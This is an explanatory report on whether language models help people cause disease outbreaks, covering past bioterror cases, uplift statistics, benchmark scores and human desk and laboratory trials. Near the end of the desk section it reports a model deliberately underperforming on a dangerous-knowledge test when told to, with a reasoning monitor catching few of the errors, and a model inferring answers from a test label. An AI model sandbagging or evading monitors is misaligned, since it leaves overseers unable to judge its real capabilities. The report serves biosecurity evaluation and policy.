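# Preventing deaths from disease outbreaks that language models helped to cause: measurement, attribution and policy options

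## What is an outbreak attributed to language model assistance, and has one happened?

An outbreak attributed to language model assistance is one that somebody caused, deliberately or recklessly, with help from an AI system such as ChatGPT, and that would not have happened, or would have harmed fewer people, without that help. No case is publicly known as of early December 2026. The worry is about future outbreaks, because language models have become good at answering laboratory questions and a contagious disease can do damage on a scale that other weapons available to terrorists cannot. *Going Viral*, an article on bioterrorism from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, compares the handful of deaths in a typical gun or bomb attack with the millions that a weapon resembling COVID-19 might cause.

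### The terms

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that answers questions and carries out tasks in words and code. Training produces a long list of numbers, called the model's weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model and alter it. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, so the provider sees users' requests and can refuse them. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, and the developer cannot see what people do with the downloaded copies or take them back.

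Biological design tools are AI models trained on biological data such as genetic sequences. They can, for example, predict a protein's shape or propose a new protein, but outsiders find them hard to use. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes how its writer, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, looked up a half-remembered protein in the database of AlphaFold (Google DeepMind's structure predictor) and could make little of the results. Chatbots, by contrast, explain things to people who don't know the jargon. The two are starting to merge. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank, told Transformer that he expects people to put biology questions to AI agents (programs built on language models that carry out many steps on their own), which will run the design tools and explain the output in ordinary language.

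Uplift is how much better people do a task with a model than with the resources they would otherwise have, usually the internet. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) uses the word more loosely, to mean that AI speeds up complex research and reduces the need for human expertise. The comparison makes the word useful, because a chatbot gives no uplift if a search engine would have served someone just as well, however alarming the transcript looks. A model can still give uplift when the facts are already public. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risk, points out that a finished answer is very different from scattered pieces that a searcher would probably fail to find.

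Dual-use research is legitimate research whose results or methods could also cause harm, and much of biology is dual-use. During the COVID-19 pandemic, according to Chan and colleagues, scientists used protein models both to predict how the virus might escape immunity and to speed up work on vaccines. The predictions about immune escape could also interest someone who wanted to cause harm. Because legitimate and harmful work overlap in this way, serious proposals don't call for models to refuse to discuss biology altogether.

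### Natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks

Most outbreaks are natural: a pathogen spreads among people or jumps from animals, and no one meant or mishandled anything. Accidental outbreaks start when a pathogen escapes from a laboratory or a weapons programme. Deliberate outbreaks start with somebody's decision to make others ill. (Specialists call protection against accidents biosafety and protection against deliberate misuse biosecurity.)

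The boundaries are clear in principle but can be very hard to establish after an outbreak. Manheim and Lewis (2022), in *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, collected 71 incidents in which people were responsible for an exposure to a dangerous pathogen, most of them laboratory accidents that harmed few people or none. The largest by far was the influenza epidemic of 1977, which infected millions. Manheim and Lewis regard it as near-certain that human action introduced that virus, but decades of study have not settled whether the cause was a vaccine trial, a laboratory accident or deliberate release, all of which they list as reasonable explanations.

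An outbreak can be attributed to a language model only if three conditions hold. Someone must have caused it through a deliberate or reckless act, and that person must have used a model to prepare the act. It must also be true that without the model, the attempt would have failed, come later or done less harm.

The last condition is the hardest to meet and the easiest to leave out of a headline. Chat logs on a suspect's laptop would show that the suspect used a model but would not, by themselves, show that the suspect needed it. The definition also excludes an ordinary laboratory accident involving a scientist who had earlier asked a chatbot for help with routine work, because no one acted deliberately or recklessly.

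For a group of people who had assistance, the attributable fraction is the share of their successes that would not have happened without it. If a proportion *p*₁ of assisted people succeed, and a proportion *p*₀ of otherwise similar people succeed without assistance, the fraction is (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁. In a hypothetical case where 3 in 1,000 people succeed with a model and 2 in 1,000 succeed without one, the fraction is one third. The formula assumes that the model never ruins an attempt that would otherwise have worked. If bad advice sometimes does that, the true share is higher than the formula gives. In either case, the fraction describes the group, and it can't be used to tell which particular successes depended on the model.

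### What non-state attackers have done so far

Few biological terrorist events are on record. *Going Viral* counts 38 among the more than 200,000 terrorist events that the Global Terrorism Database lists for 1970 to 2019. *Bioterrorism*, a study of the same database and years, counts 33, with 9 deaths and 806 injuries. Both counts are about 0.02 percent of all attacks.

One event accounts for most of those injuries. In September and October 1984, 751 people in and around The Dalles, Oregon, fell ill with salmonella. *A large community outbreak of salmonellosis caused by intentional contamination* (1997) describes how health investigators traced most cases to ten restaurants, and how a later criminal investigation found that members of a religious commune had contaminated the food on purpose. The members, known as Rajneeshees, wanted to keep residents from voting in a local election. Forty-five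 people went to hospital and nobody died, though *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* mentions a pregnant woman and her newborn who barely survived.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that wanted mass death, tried biological attacks on Tokyo in the 1990s and failed. Manheim and Lewis note that the cult had far more money than nearly any terrorist group and that the authorities did almost nothing to stop its biological work, so the failure isn't explained by a lack of money or by police interference. Aum is better known for releasing the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Transformer gives the toll as 14 dead, and The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* gives it as 13 dead and thousands injured. Sarin is a chemical weapon, so these deaths don't belong in a count of deaths from biological attacks, although they regularly come up in discussions of AI and bioweapons.

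The deadliest of the three cases came in autumn 2001, when someone posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and two senators. *Investigation of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, United States, 2001* (Jernigan, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2002) identified 22 cases of anthrax. Eleven people had skin infections, and all of them survived. The other 11 had inhaled the bacteria, and 5 of them died. Twelve of the 22 victims handled mail for a living and were not the intended targets. Investigators later concluded that the sender was a US biodefence researcher who had taken the anthrax from his own laboratory.

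Beside what state programmes have done, by accident or design, the terrorists' toll is small.

| Event | Who was responsible | Recorded toll |
|---|---|---|
| Rhodesia, late 1970s | The government, on recent analyses, with some dispute | Thousands infected, at least 82 dead |
| Sverdlovsk, Soviet Union, 1979 | A state weapons programme, by accident | More than 100 dead |
| Oregon, 1984 | Members of a religious commune | 751 ill, no deaths |
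| Tokyo, 1990s (biological attempts only) | Aum Shinrikyo | None known |
| United States, 2001 | A biodefence researcher, investigators concluded | 22 ill, 5 dead |

The table contains no terrorist pandemic. Anthrax does not normally pass from person to person, and the Oregon outbreak came mainly from contaminated food. *Going Viral* reports no evidence that terrorists have ever carried out a successful mass-casualty attack with a contagious agent. So the event people fear most from AI assistance has no precedent, with or without AI, and past events are only a limited guide to its probability.

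### Why such attacks have been rare

The usual explanation for why deliberate outbreaks are rare is that few people have both the motive and the skill to cause one. There is evidence that each is scarce. Once a language model can supply some of the skill, the shortage of skill prevents fewer outbreaks, but the shortage of motive still limits how many people try.

Few people have a motive to start an outbreak deliberately. Transformer notes that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, so many people have relevant training, but almost none of them have ever attacked anyone. David Manheim, co-author of the incident list, told Transformer that most people don't want to do terrorism. Even among terrorists, contagious weapons have limited appeal. *Going Viral* says that groups with national or political aims have a strong reason to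 avoid them, because the disease would spread to their own supporters. The exceptions are apocalyptic cults and others who want most of humanity gone, and such groups are few.

Skill also seems to be scarce. Aum had the motive and the money but failed, and the 2001 sender, who succeeded, had years of professional training. Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5 (Britain's domestic security service), said that many terrorists would "dearly love" to have chemical, biological or radiological weapons but have not found them easy to get. LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail* reports his remarks, which he made while taking questions after a speech on 13 October 2026.

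The concern is that some people may have the motive to cause an outbreak but lack the skill, so their attempts now fail or never begin. If only motive were scarce, better chatbots would change little. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, argues in an essay that Transformer quotes that renting a powerful AI gives intelligence to people who are malicious but otherwise average, and he fears there are many of them. Nobody knows how many there are, and there is no good data to answer Transformer's question of whether a typical American mass shooter would choose a pathogen over a gun if he had the option. Researchers can, however, measure how much a model raises an unskilled person's chance of success.

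### Has it happened?

No one has publicly established that a language model helped to cause an outbreak. No government, court or health agency is known to have attributed an outbreak, or a single death from one, to such help. In his October speech, McCallum called the use of AI for bioweapons "not yet realised", but named it as the misuse that concerned him most. The same month, Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* found no public evidence of an AI agent starting a weapons project or releasing a pathogen on its own initiative.

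University of Cambridge research published in July 2026 found Boko Haram militants using several of the best-known models, partly to design explosives, according to The Irish Times. The closest to a biological case is an alleged plot in India in 2025. Police there suspected a doctor and others of using chatbots and AI search tools to find out about ricin, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, which relays reporting by The Guardian. It is unclear whether the answers helped. Ricin is a toxin that does not spread between people, so even a completed attack would have been a poisoning rather than an outbreak. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five more cases, in which scientists had used its model Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons, according to Gounder (2026) in *Anthropic report*. No report links any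 of the five to an illness.

No case is known, but one could have gone undetected. The world learned of Aum's biological attempts only because the cult later attacked the subway with gas and police then investigated its other activities. Manheim and Lewis treat their own list as an underestimate for similar reasons. A large outbreak would be hard to miss, but investigators might not identify its cause, and a failed attempt with a chatbot's help could easily leave no public trace.

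### Who might try, and where policy can act

Uplift depends on who receives it. A lone novice with little or no laboratory training has the most to learn from a model but is the least able to act on its advice. Chan and colleagues expect such people to gain information and help with troubleshooting but still be held back by their lack of practical skill. A trained individual starts from a much better position, especially one who, like the 2001 sender, works in a laboratory and already has legitimate access. An organised group can pool money and skills, so it may be able to act on advice that one person could not. States have their own specialists and need a chatbot least, but Chan and colleagues add that even a small improvement could matter more in a state's hands because of the state's other resources.

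Experts disagree about which of these deserves most attention. McCallum stressed "comparatively low sophistication actors". Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and international security at King's College London, described to The Guardian the case of researchers who already have what they need and whose expertise AI would amplify. According to Digi24's summary, experts see organisations with their own resources as the more immediate risk. The disagreement is partly about what to count, since novices are far more numerous but institutions are far more capable. It matters in practice because a safeguard that stops an anonymous member of the public may not stop a professional with a plausible reason to ask. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said in a Financial Times article republished by The Irish Times that there is no scientific consensus yet on how large the AI risk in biology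 is.

Policy can act at several points between a person's intent to cause an outbreak and a death. A developer can withhold a model, train it to refuse, or block certain requests, though blocking works only while the model stays on the provider's computers. Somebody with complete instructions still needs physical materials, and sellers of made-to-order DNA can check what customers order and who they are. Chan and colleagues call DNA synthesis a critical control point because it turns a digital design into a molecule. After a release, preventing deaths depends on how soon doctors and laboratories notice something unusual, and how fast treatment, vaccines and protective measures reach people.

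The 2001 anthrax attacks give some idea of how much early warning helps. When staff in Senator Tom Daschle's office opened a letter containing powder on 15 October, they recognised the danger, and the people exposed quickly received preventive treatment. Nasal swabs found anthrax in 28 of 625 people who might have been exposed in the building. None of the 22 patients whom Jernigan and colleagues list was a member of the senator's office staff. Four postal workers living in Maryland and Virginia fell ill the day after the letter was opened, and two of them died. This isn't a controlled comparison, since the exposures differed, but the office had a warning that the postal workers did not. Unlike controls on models, detection and response work whatever the cause of an outbreak. *Going Viral* recommends broad investment in resilience to disease for this reason, arguing that responding to a man-made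 pandemic would not differ drastically from responding to a natural one.

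## How much do language models help people with biology tasks at a desk?

People who have never studied biology answer hard laboratory questions several times as accurately with a language model as similar people do with only a search engine. Biologists with doctorates also write better technical plans with a model than without one, although every plan in Anthropic's 2026 trials still contained errors that would have made it fail. All of this evidence comes from desk work, in which participants answer questions or write documents but don't handle samples.

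### Calculating uplift

To measure uplift, researchers compare two groups of similar people, one with a model and one without. In a hypothetical trial, 30 of 100 novices succeed at a task with a model, while 15 of another 100 succeed with the internet alone. As before, *p*₁ is the success rate with the model (here 0.30) and *p*₀ is the rate without it (here 0.15).

| Measure | Formula | Invented trial |
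|---|---|---|
| Difference | *p*₁ − *p*₀ | 15 percentage points |
| Ratio | *p*₁ / *p*₀ | 2 |
| Odds ratio | [*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)] / [*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀)] | About 2.4 |

The attributable fraction is 1 − 1/ratio, so in this trial half of the assisted successes would not have happened without the model. The odds ratio compares successes per failure instead of successes per person. Statisticians like it because it is easy to use in their models, but it is always further from 1 than the plain ratio. A reader who takes an odds ratio of 2.4 to mean 2.4 times as many successes will overestimate the effect.

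A trial with different volunteers would have given slightly different numbers. A 95 percent confidence interval shows how much this matters: if researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true value. For the difference, the usual approximation is

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) ± 1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*₀],

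where *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the sizes of the two groups. The invented trial gives an interval of about 4 to 26 points, so the model probably helped, but perhaps only a little. With the same success rates and only 20 people in each group, the interval runs from about −10 to 40 points. That smaller trial would be compatible with a useless model and also with a very dangerous one. Several of the real trials had groups smaller than 20.

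Uplift is how much better people do on a task with a model than without it. A model's own test score doesn't measure this, because the test involves only the model. A model with a high score gives little uplift to someone who can't tell its good answers from its bad ones. The score is still an early warning that is easy to get, since a model that can't answer virology questions can't help anyone with virology.

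### Question sets

The best-known question set is the Virology Capabilities Test, developed by SecureBio. Virologists who had doctorates or were close to finishing them wrote and reviewed its 322 questions about laboratory work that has gone wrong. Each question describes a situation, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. An answer earns credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones, so a random guess would be right about one time in 16 on a question with four statements and about one time in 1,000 on a question with ten.

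The test is hard for specialists too. SecureBio's 36 experts averaged 22.1 percent, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document in which the developer reports the model's tests and safeguards. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 55.8 percent. Anthropic reports 59 percent for Claude Opus 5, released in July. In May, Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* put the newest models at 55 to 61 percent and compared this to the performance of teams of top virologists.

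Models do not beat experts on everything. OpenAI also gives its models open-ended questions about mistakes in common published protocols. Astra scored 41 percent on these, below the threshold of 54 percent that separates the top fifth of 19 scientists with doctorates from the rest. On a similar set built from unpublished protocols, Astra scored 48 percent, above the threshold of 36 percent. SecureBio tested a pre-release version of Astra, which got the highest score SecureBio had recorded on the virology test. On two other biology sets, it scored about the same as OpenAI's previous model or lower.

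Longer tasks are somewhat more realistic, because the model has to carry out many steps instead of choosing between statements. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 0.80 and 0.87 on two long virology design tasks, and it considers scores above 0.80 notable. Results are more mixed when the answer can't be in the scientific literature. Astra fell short of OpenAI's threshold in all four tests that asked it to predict unpublished laboratory measurements, but Anthropic found that Opus 5 matched leading human specialists on an unpublished sequence-design problem. None of these tests includes a person using the model, so they don't measure uplift.

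### Novices with and without models

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices tasks from eight collections, including the Virology Capabilities Test. ("In silico" means on a computer.) The researchers were mainly from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. Ten of the novices, who had studied subjects such as English, psychology and film, worked through the question sets over two months, alternating between tasks with models and tasks without. The other 47 could program, and each typically did one long task, either with models or without.

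Participants with models could consult several of them and compare the answers, as a determined person would. The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved task. Those without models could search the web, with Google's AI summaries switched off.

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as the controls, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. The figure seems to be an odds ratio, because they describe the interval as an odds ratio's and report that accuracy itself rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, which is nearer three and a half times. The effect is large by either measure.

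On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices went from far below the experts to slightly above them:

| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
| Novices with a search engine | 5.1% |
| Experts without models | 22.2% |
| Novices with mid-2025 models | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 55.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 alone | 59% |

The rows are only roughly comparable. The novices answered 60 of the questions, and the experts each took a portion of the test. Assisted novices beat experts on three of the four sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores, but the novices could spend an hour and a half or more on each question, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes. The experts also worked without models, so the result doesn't show that assisted novices would beat assisted experts.

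Models made no clear difference on one of the eight collections, a long virology design task on which the controls did slightly better (0.58 against 0.53). Both groups had received the key scientific paper beforehand. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models helped less because participants could read the paper instead of searching for information. They had also accidentally omitted part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so the result is weak evidence. It is consistent with Götting's point that a finished answer is more useful than scattered pieces.

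The models often did better alone than novices did when using them. On a set of molecular biology questions, models alone scored 0.49 and novices using models scored 0.25. Novices deferred to the models too little, and those who deferred more did better. But novices have no reliable way of knowing when to defer, so the models' solo scores don't show what a novice can achieve with them. Participants who said they were 100 percent confident in an answer were right about 45 percent of the time with a model and about 35 percent of the time without one.

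The study's most quoted finding is that 89.6 percent of assisted participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. That figure counts everyone whose written comments, which language models helped to classify, gave no sign of trouble with safeguards. The suggested prompts for those comments asked about frustrations in general but didn't mention refusals. Several of the question sets also cover ordinary laboratory biology, which a model has little reason to refuse. The finding is good evidence that safeguards in mid-2025 rarely hindered this kind of work, but weaker evidence about what would happen to someone who openly asked for help with a weapon.

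### Planning trials

In planning trials, people write a plan or a full protocol, and experts grade it. Writing a plan is closer to what an attacker would have to do than ticking correct statements in a list, but plans are harder to grade because nobody can carry them out to see whether they work.

The first large trials found no significant benefit from using language models. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) summarises the one that the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, published in 2024. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) RAND asked 15 teams to plan a biological attack, giving some teams the internet and others the internet plus a model from summer 2023. The viability of the plans did not differ significantly between the two groups (*p* = 0.64, meaning that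 if the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 64 percent of the time).

OpenAI's trial of GPT-4, from the same year, had 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to the model raised accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for the experts and by 0.25 for the students, and neither gain was statistically significant. Both trials were reasonable evidence about the models of 2023, though RAND's had only 15 teams and could easily have missed a moderate effect. People still cite them as evidence that the risk is overblown, but today's models are far more capable.

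Anthropic has since published more of these trials than its competitors. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers in July 2025 and listed a human trial for Anthropic but none for the other six, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had a version of Claude without its safeguards.

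A later trial, of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, used more expert participants and stricter grading. Anthropic gave biologists with doctorates, but no weapons background, 16 hours each to write a complete protocol for a difficult piece of virology that had already been published. Graders scored the protocols on a 96-point scale and checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the whole procedure.

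The assisted participants reportedly scored 0.64 of the maximum, about 1.7 times the 0.37 scored by those with only the internet. The trial had 28 human participants, of whom 12 used Mythos Preview, 10 used the older Claude Opus 4.6 and six were in the control group. Accounts of the trial sometimes mention 33 experts, but that figure includes five runs in which the model worked alone. Anthropic calls the improvement over the control group significant, but six people are too few to estimate its size precisely.

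The number of critical failures is less alarming than the scores. Protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and the best had two, so none would have worked. The averages for the older models also show how noisy results from such small groups are. Opus 4.6 users averaged 6.6 failures, while users of its predecessor, Opus 4.5, averaged 5.6 in an earlier trial. The newer model seems unlikely to have been worse at virology. The earlier group could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three, and with ten people in each group, chance could account for the rest of the difference.

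Anthropic also had more than a dozen specialists test Mythos Preview and rate its help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, meaning that its information saves an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave it a 3, meaning that it was comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it a 4. Several noticed that the model helped most in areas where they knew least, though one pointed out that people are also worst at spotting errors in those areas. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a George Mason University professor who has interviewed veterans of cold war weapons programmes, similarly told Hindustan Times that people who need a model's help won't know when its advice is bad.

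### Rules for declaring a threshold exceeded

A capability threshold is a level of measured ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or withhold a model. Developers have used quite different rules to decide which results count as reaching it.

OpenAI mostly compares the model's own score with that of a strong expert, at about the 80th percentile. This is simple, but without a control group it measures what the model knows, not how much it helps people. For the virology protocol, Anthropic judges the quality of the assisted work, and counts a result as notable if participants average fewer than 1.8 critical failures out of 18. Participants using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, well outside that threshold. A model could cut failures from ten to three and still not meet it, which makes sense if three failures ruin the protocol as surely as ten, but much less sense if the user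 can find and fix the last three.

Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, propose a rule based on uplift itself. They compare people who plan with a model from the start against people who plan without one, and plans before and after their writers revise them with a model. Uplift counts as material only if at least one measure of plan quality improves in both comparisons. Each improvement must be statistically significant at the 5 percent level after a Bonferroni correction, which makes the test stricter as the number of measures grows, because checking many measures is likely to produce some significant results by chance. Each improvement must also be at least 10 percent of the measure's full range, so that a trivial gain doesn't count just because the trial was large enough to detect it.

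They tested the rule on a pre-release model with 527 participants, who wrote attack plans covering all four kinds of weapon. The participants had some relevant coursework but no degree in the field, and the graders did not know who had used the model. In biology, graders rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 19 percent of cases, but the plans showed no material uplift; only the radiological plans did. A transcript that sounds expert is therefore a poor guide to whether the user wrote a better plan.

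Fixing the rule before seeing the data is better than deciding afterwards what counts, but requiring a rise of ten percentage points can miss important changes in rare outcomes. One panel estimated that the assisted biology plans had an average chance of only 2.6 percent of causing mass casualties. Even if the unassisted plans had no chance at all, the rise would have been far below ten points. Other measures, such as accuracy and completeness, could still have triggered the rule. But for an event as deadly as an epidemic, a rise from 0.5 to 2.6 percent would matter a great deal, and a rule that also used the ratio of the two chances would detect it.

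### What can distort the results

Refusals can lower a model's score on questions it could have answered. On a set of 60 questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63 percent unadjusted and 90 percent when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, which it does to get an upper bound. SecureBio drops the refused questions instead, and Zhang and colleagues scored refusals as zero when they tested models alone on the long virology task. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Astra scores 56 percent if refusals count as wrong, about 60 if they are dropped and about 63 if they count as correct. The unadjusted score is the best guide to what an ordinary user of the hosted model would get, and the adjusted scores come closer to what someone could get from a copy without safeguards.

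Trials measure less uplift when participants use the model poorly. The novices in Zhang's study left much of the models' ability unused, and Anthropic says that even researchers with long experience of language models find it hard to get the most out of them. Uplift could therefore grow as people get more practice, even without a new model.

The control group causes a different problem, because search engines now put AI-written summaries at the top of their results, and control participants who read them are getting help from AI. If such summaries raised the number of unassisted successes in the invented trial from 15 to 22, the ratio would fall from 2 to about 1.4, even though the model would be just as helpful. Zhang and colleagues switched the summaries off to avoid this. Anthropic uses the tools available in 2023 as its baseline, which is the right comparison for judging how much AI has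 changed the risk overall. But a government deciding whether to restrict one model needs a baseline of what people could do with all the other models they would still have.

Tests also become less informative once models score near the maximum or far above the expert baseline, and OpenAI is considering retiring two of its four tests of practical laboratory knowledge for this reason. Other tests accidentally give away information about the answers. OpenAI dropped a protein test after some interim versions of its model inferred from a label in the test software that each question had only one right answer.

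A model could also score badly on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 85 to 69 percent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the deliberate errors. Astra did this only because it was told to, but OpenAI says it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that underperformed covertly.

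Developers mostly run these tests themselves, on products they want to sell. They also bring in outside organizations. Deloitte graded Anthropic's 2025 planning trial, and SecureBio tested Astra before release. But the developer still chooses what to test, what to publish and how to interpret the results. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind against STREAM, a standard for reporting such tests. According to Gupta and colleagues, no model report has met STREAM's criteria in full.

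Developers also drop human trials first when time is short. Anthropic ran none for Claude Opus 5 because it judged the model no more capable overall than its earlier Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It placed the model below its threshold for novel weapons, but acknowledged that this decision was much less clear than before. In its *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, the outside reviewer MCNAIR urged Anthropic to run more tests with people and conduct independent risk assessments.

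## How much do they help people at a laboratory bench?

In the only large randomised trial at a laboratory bench, novices with language models were no more likely to finish the work than novices with only the internet. The trial used models from mid-2025, and models of that generation made novices more than three times as accurate at the desk tasks Zhang and colleagues set. But the bench trial was too small to rule out that the models doubled the success rate, and participants with models got further on most of the intermediate steps.

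### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which the research non-profit Active Site ran from June to August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Four in five were undergraduates and half studied a biology-related subject, so these novices knew more than a random member of the public. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and 76 to use the internet alone, with AI search summaries blocked. The models ran without their safety classifiers, separate programs that check requests and answers for dangerous content.

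Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone and could retry a task as often as they liked. For each task they received a goal but no instructions for reaching it. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used a model.

All five tasks used low-risk materials. Three of them (cell culture, DNA assembly and producing a harmless virus) made up the core of the trial because together they resemble the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues chose the share of participants who completed all three as their main measure.

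| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| DNA assembly | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |
| **All three core tasks** | **5.2%** | **6.6%** |

The bottom row comes down to four people against five. As Active Site points out, one or two lucky participants could have reversed it.

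The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, but only the difference in cell culture came close to statistical significance (*p* = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, that difference was significant (80 percent against 63 percent, *p* = 0.025). I would not rely on this second result, because Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without correcting for multiple comparisons, and the people who kept attending are not quite a random sample. Participants with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

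Hong and colleagues then divided the tasks after the warm-up into 22 smaller steps, and the group with models was ahead on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the steps are not independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has passed the first four, so a modest early lead shows up again in later steps. The result is still decent evidence that models help people get started.

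Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a single statistical model. They estimate that access to language models multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 percent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (If the statistical model is right, the true value has a 95 percent chance of lying inside this interval.) For the three core tasks together, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. This analysis deserves less weight than the main result because they decided on it after seeing how few people had finished. But it is probably the best single estimate available, because it uses far more of the data than the nine successes.

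### What "not significant" means here

A non-significant result means that chance alone could plausibly have produced it, not that the models made no difference. On the main measure, the success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with models cutting the success rate by about three quarters, multiplying it by about two and a half, or having any effect in between.

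The trial's size explains most of this uncertainty. Power is the probability that a trial will detect an effect that really exists, and researchers usually want at least 80 percent. For two groups of equal size and the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₀(1 − *p*₀)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²,

where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. Suppose that models really double the success rate, from 6.6 to 13.2 percent. Then *n* = 7.84 × 0.1762 / 0.004356, or about 320 people in each group. Hong and colleagues had 77 and 76. (They used a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit and not for harm. That would lower the requirement to about 250.)

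The same formula gives very different answers for other effects:

| True effect | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Core tasks, 6.6% to 8.7% (the 1.32-fold estimate) | About 2,500 |
| Core tasks, 6.6% to 13.2% (a doubling) | About 320 |
| Core tasks, 6.6% to 19.8% (a tripling) | About 100 |
| Cell culture, 55% to 69% (the observed gap) | About 200 |

Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The sample size had been a reasonable choice, because they expected 19 percent of the control group and 40 percent of the other group to finish, and 75 people per group would have been plenty to detect a gap that size. But the tasks turned out to be much harder than the pilot tests and the experts had suggested.

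Outsiders were too optimistic about the novices as well. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a survey of 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The median forecast was that 12 percent of novices would finish with the internet alone and 27 percent with models. The virologists were furthest off, at 30 and 40 percent.

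The trial contradicts only one of this survey's two forecasts, although people often cite the survey as proof that experts overrate AI. The experts predicted that about a quarter of novices with models would finish, but only four of 77 did. They also predicted that models would multiply successes by about 2.25, which the trial can't rule out. The trial's firmest finding is that nearly all novices fail to finish this work within eight weeks, with or without a model from 2025.

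A novice's chance of making a dangerous virus could be lower than the trial's 6.6 percent, because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project, and the virus was simpler to produce than something like influenza. It could also be higher, because a real attacker could take longer than eight weeks and ask other people for help, which the trial's rules forbade.

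### Smaller laboratory studies

An earlier pilot had more worrying results but was far too small to be conclusive. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave a three-day task in basic molecular biology to ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States who had no laboratory experience. Five could use the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and the other five could use only the internet.

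| Outcome | With o1 | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Final test confirmed the product | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

If the model were useless, chance alone would produce a first-attempt gap at least this large in its favour about one time in four. Staff also helped participants in both groups who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap on the second attempt. The observations are more useful than the counts. In early practice runs with a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, the model kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had no red button.

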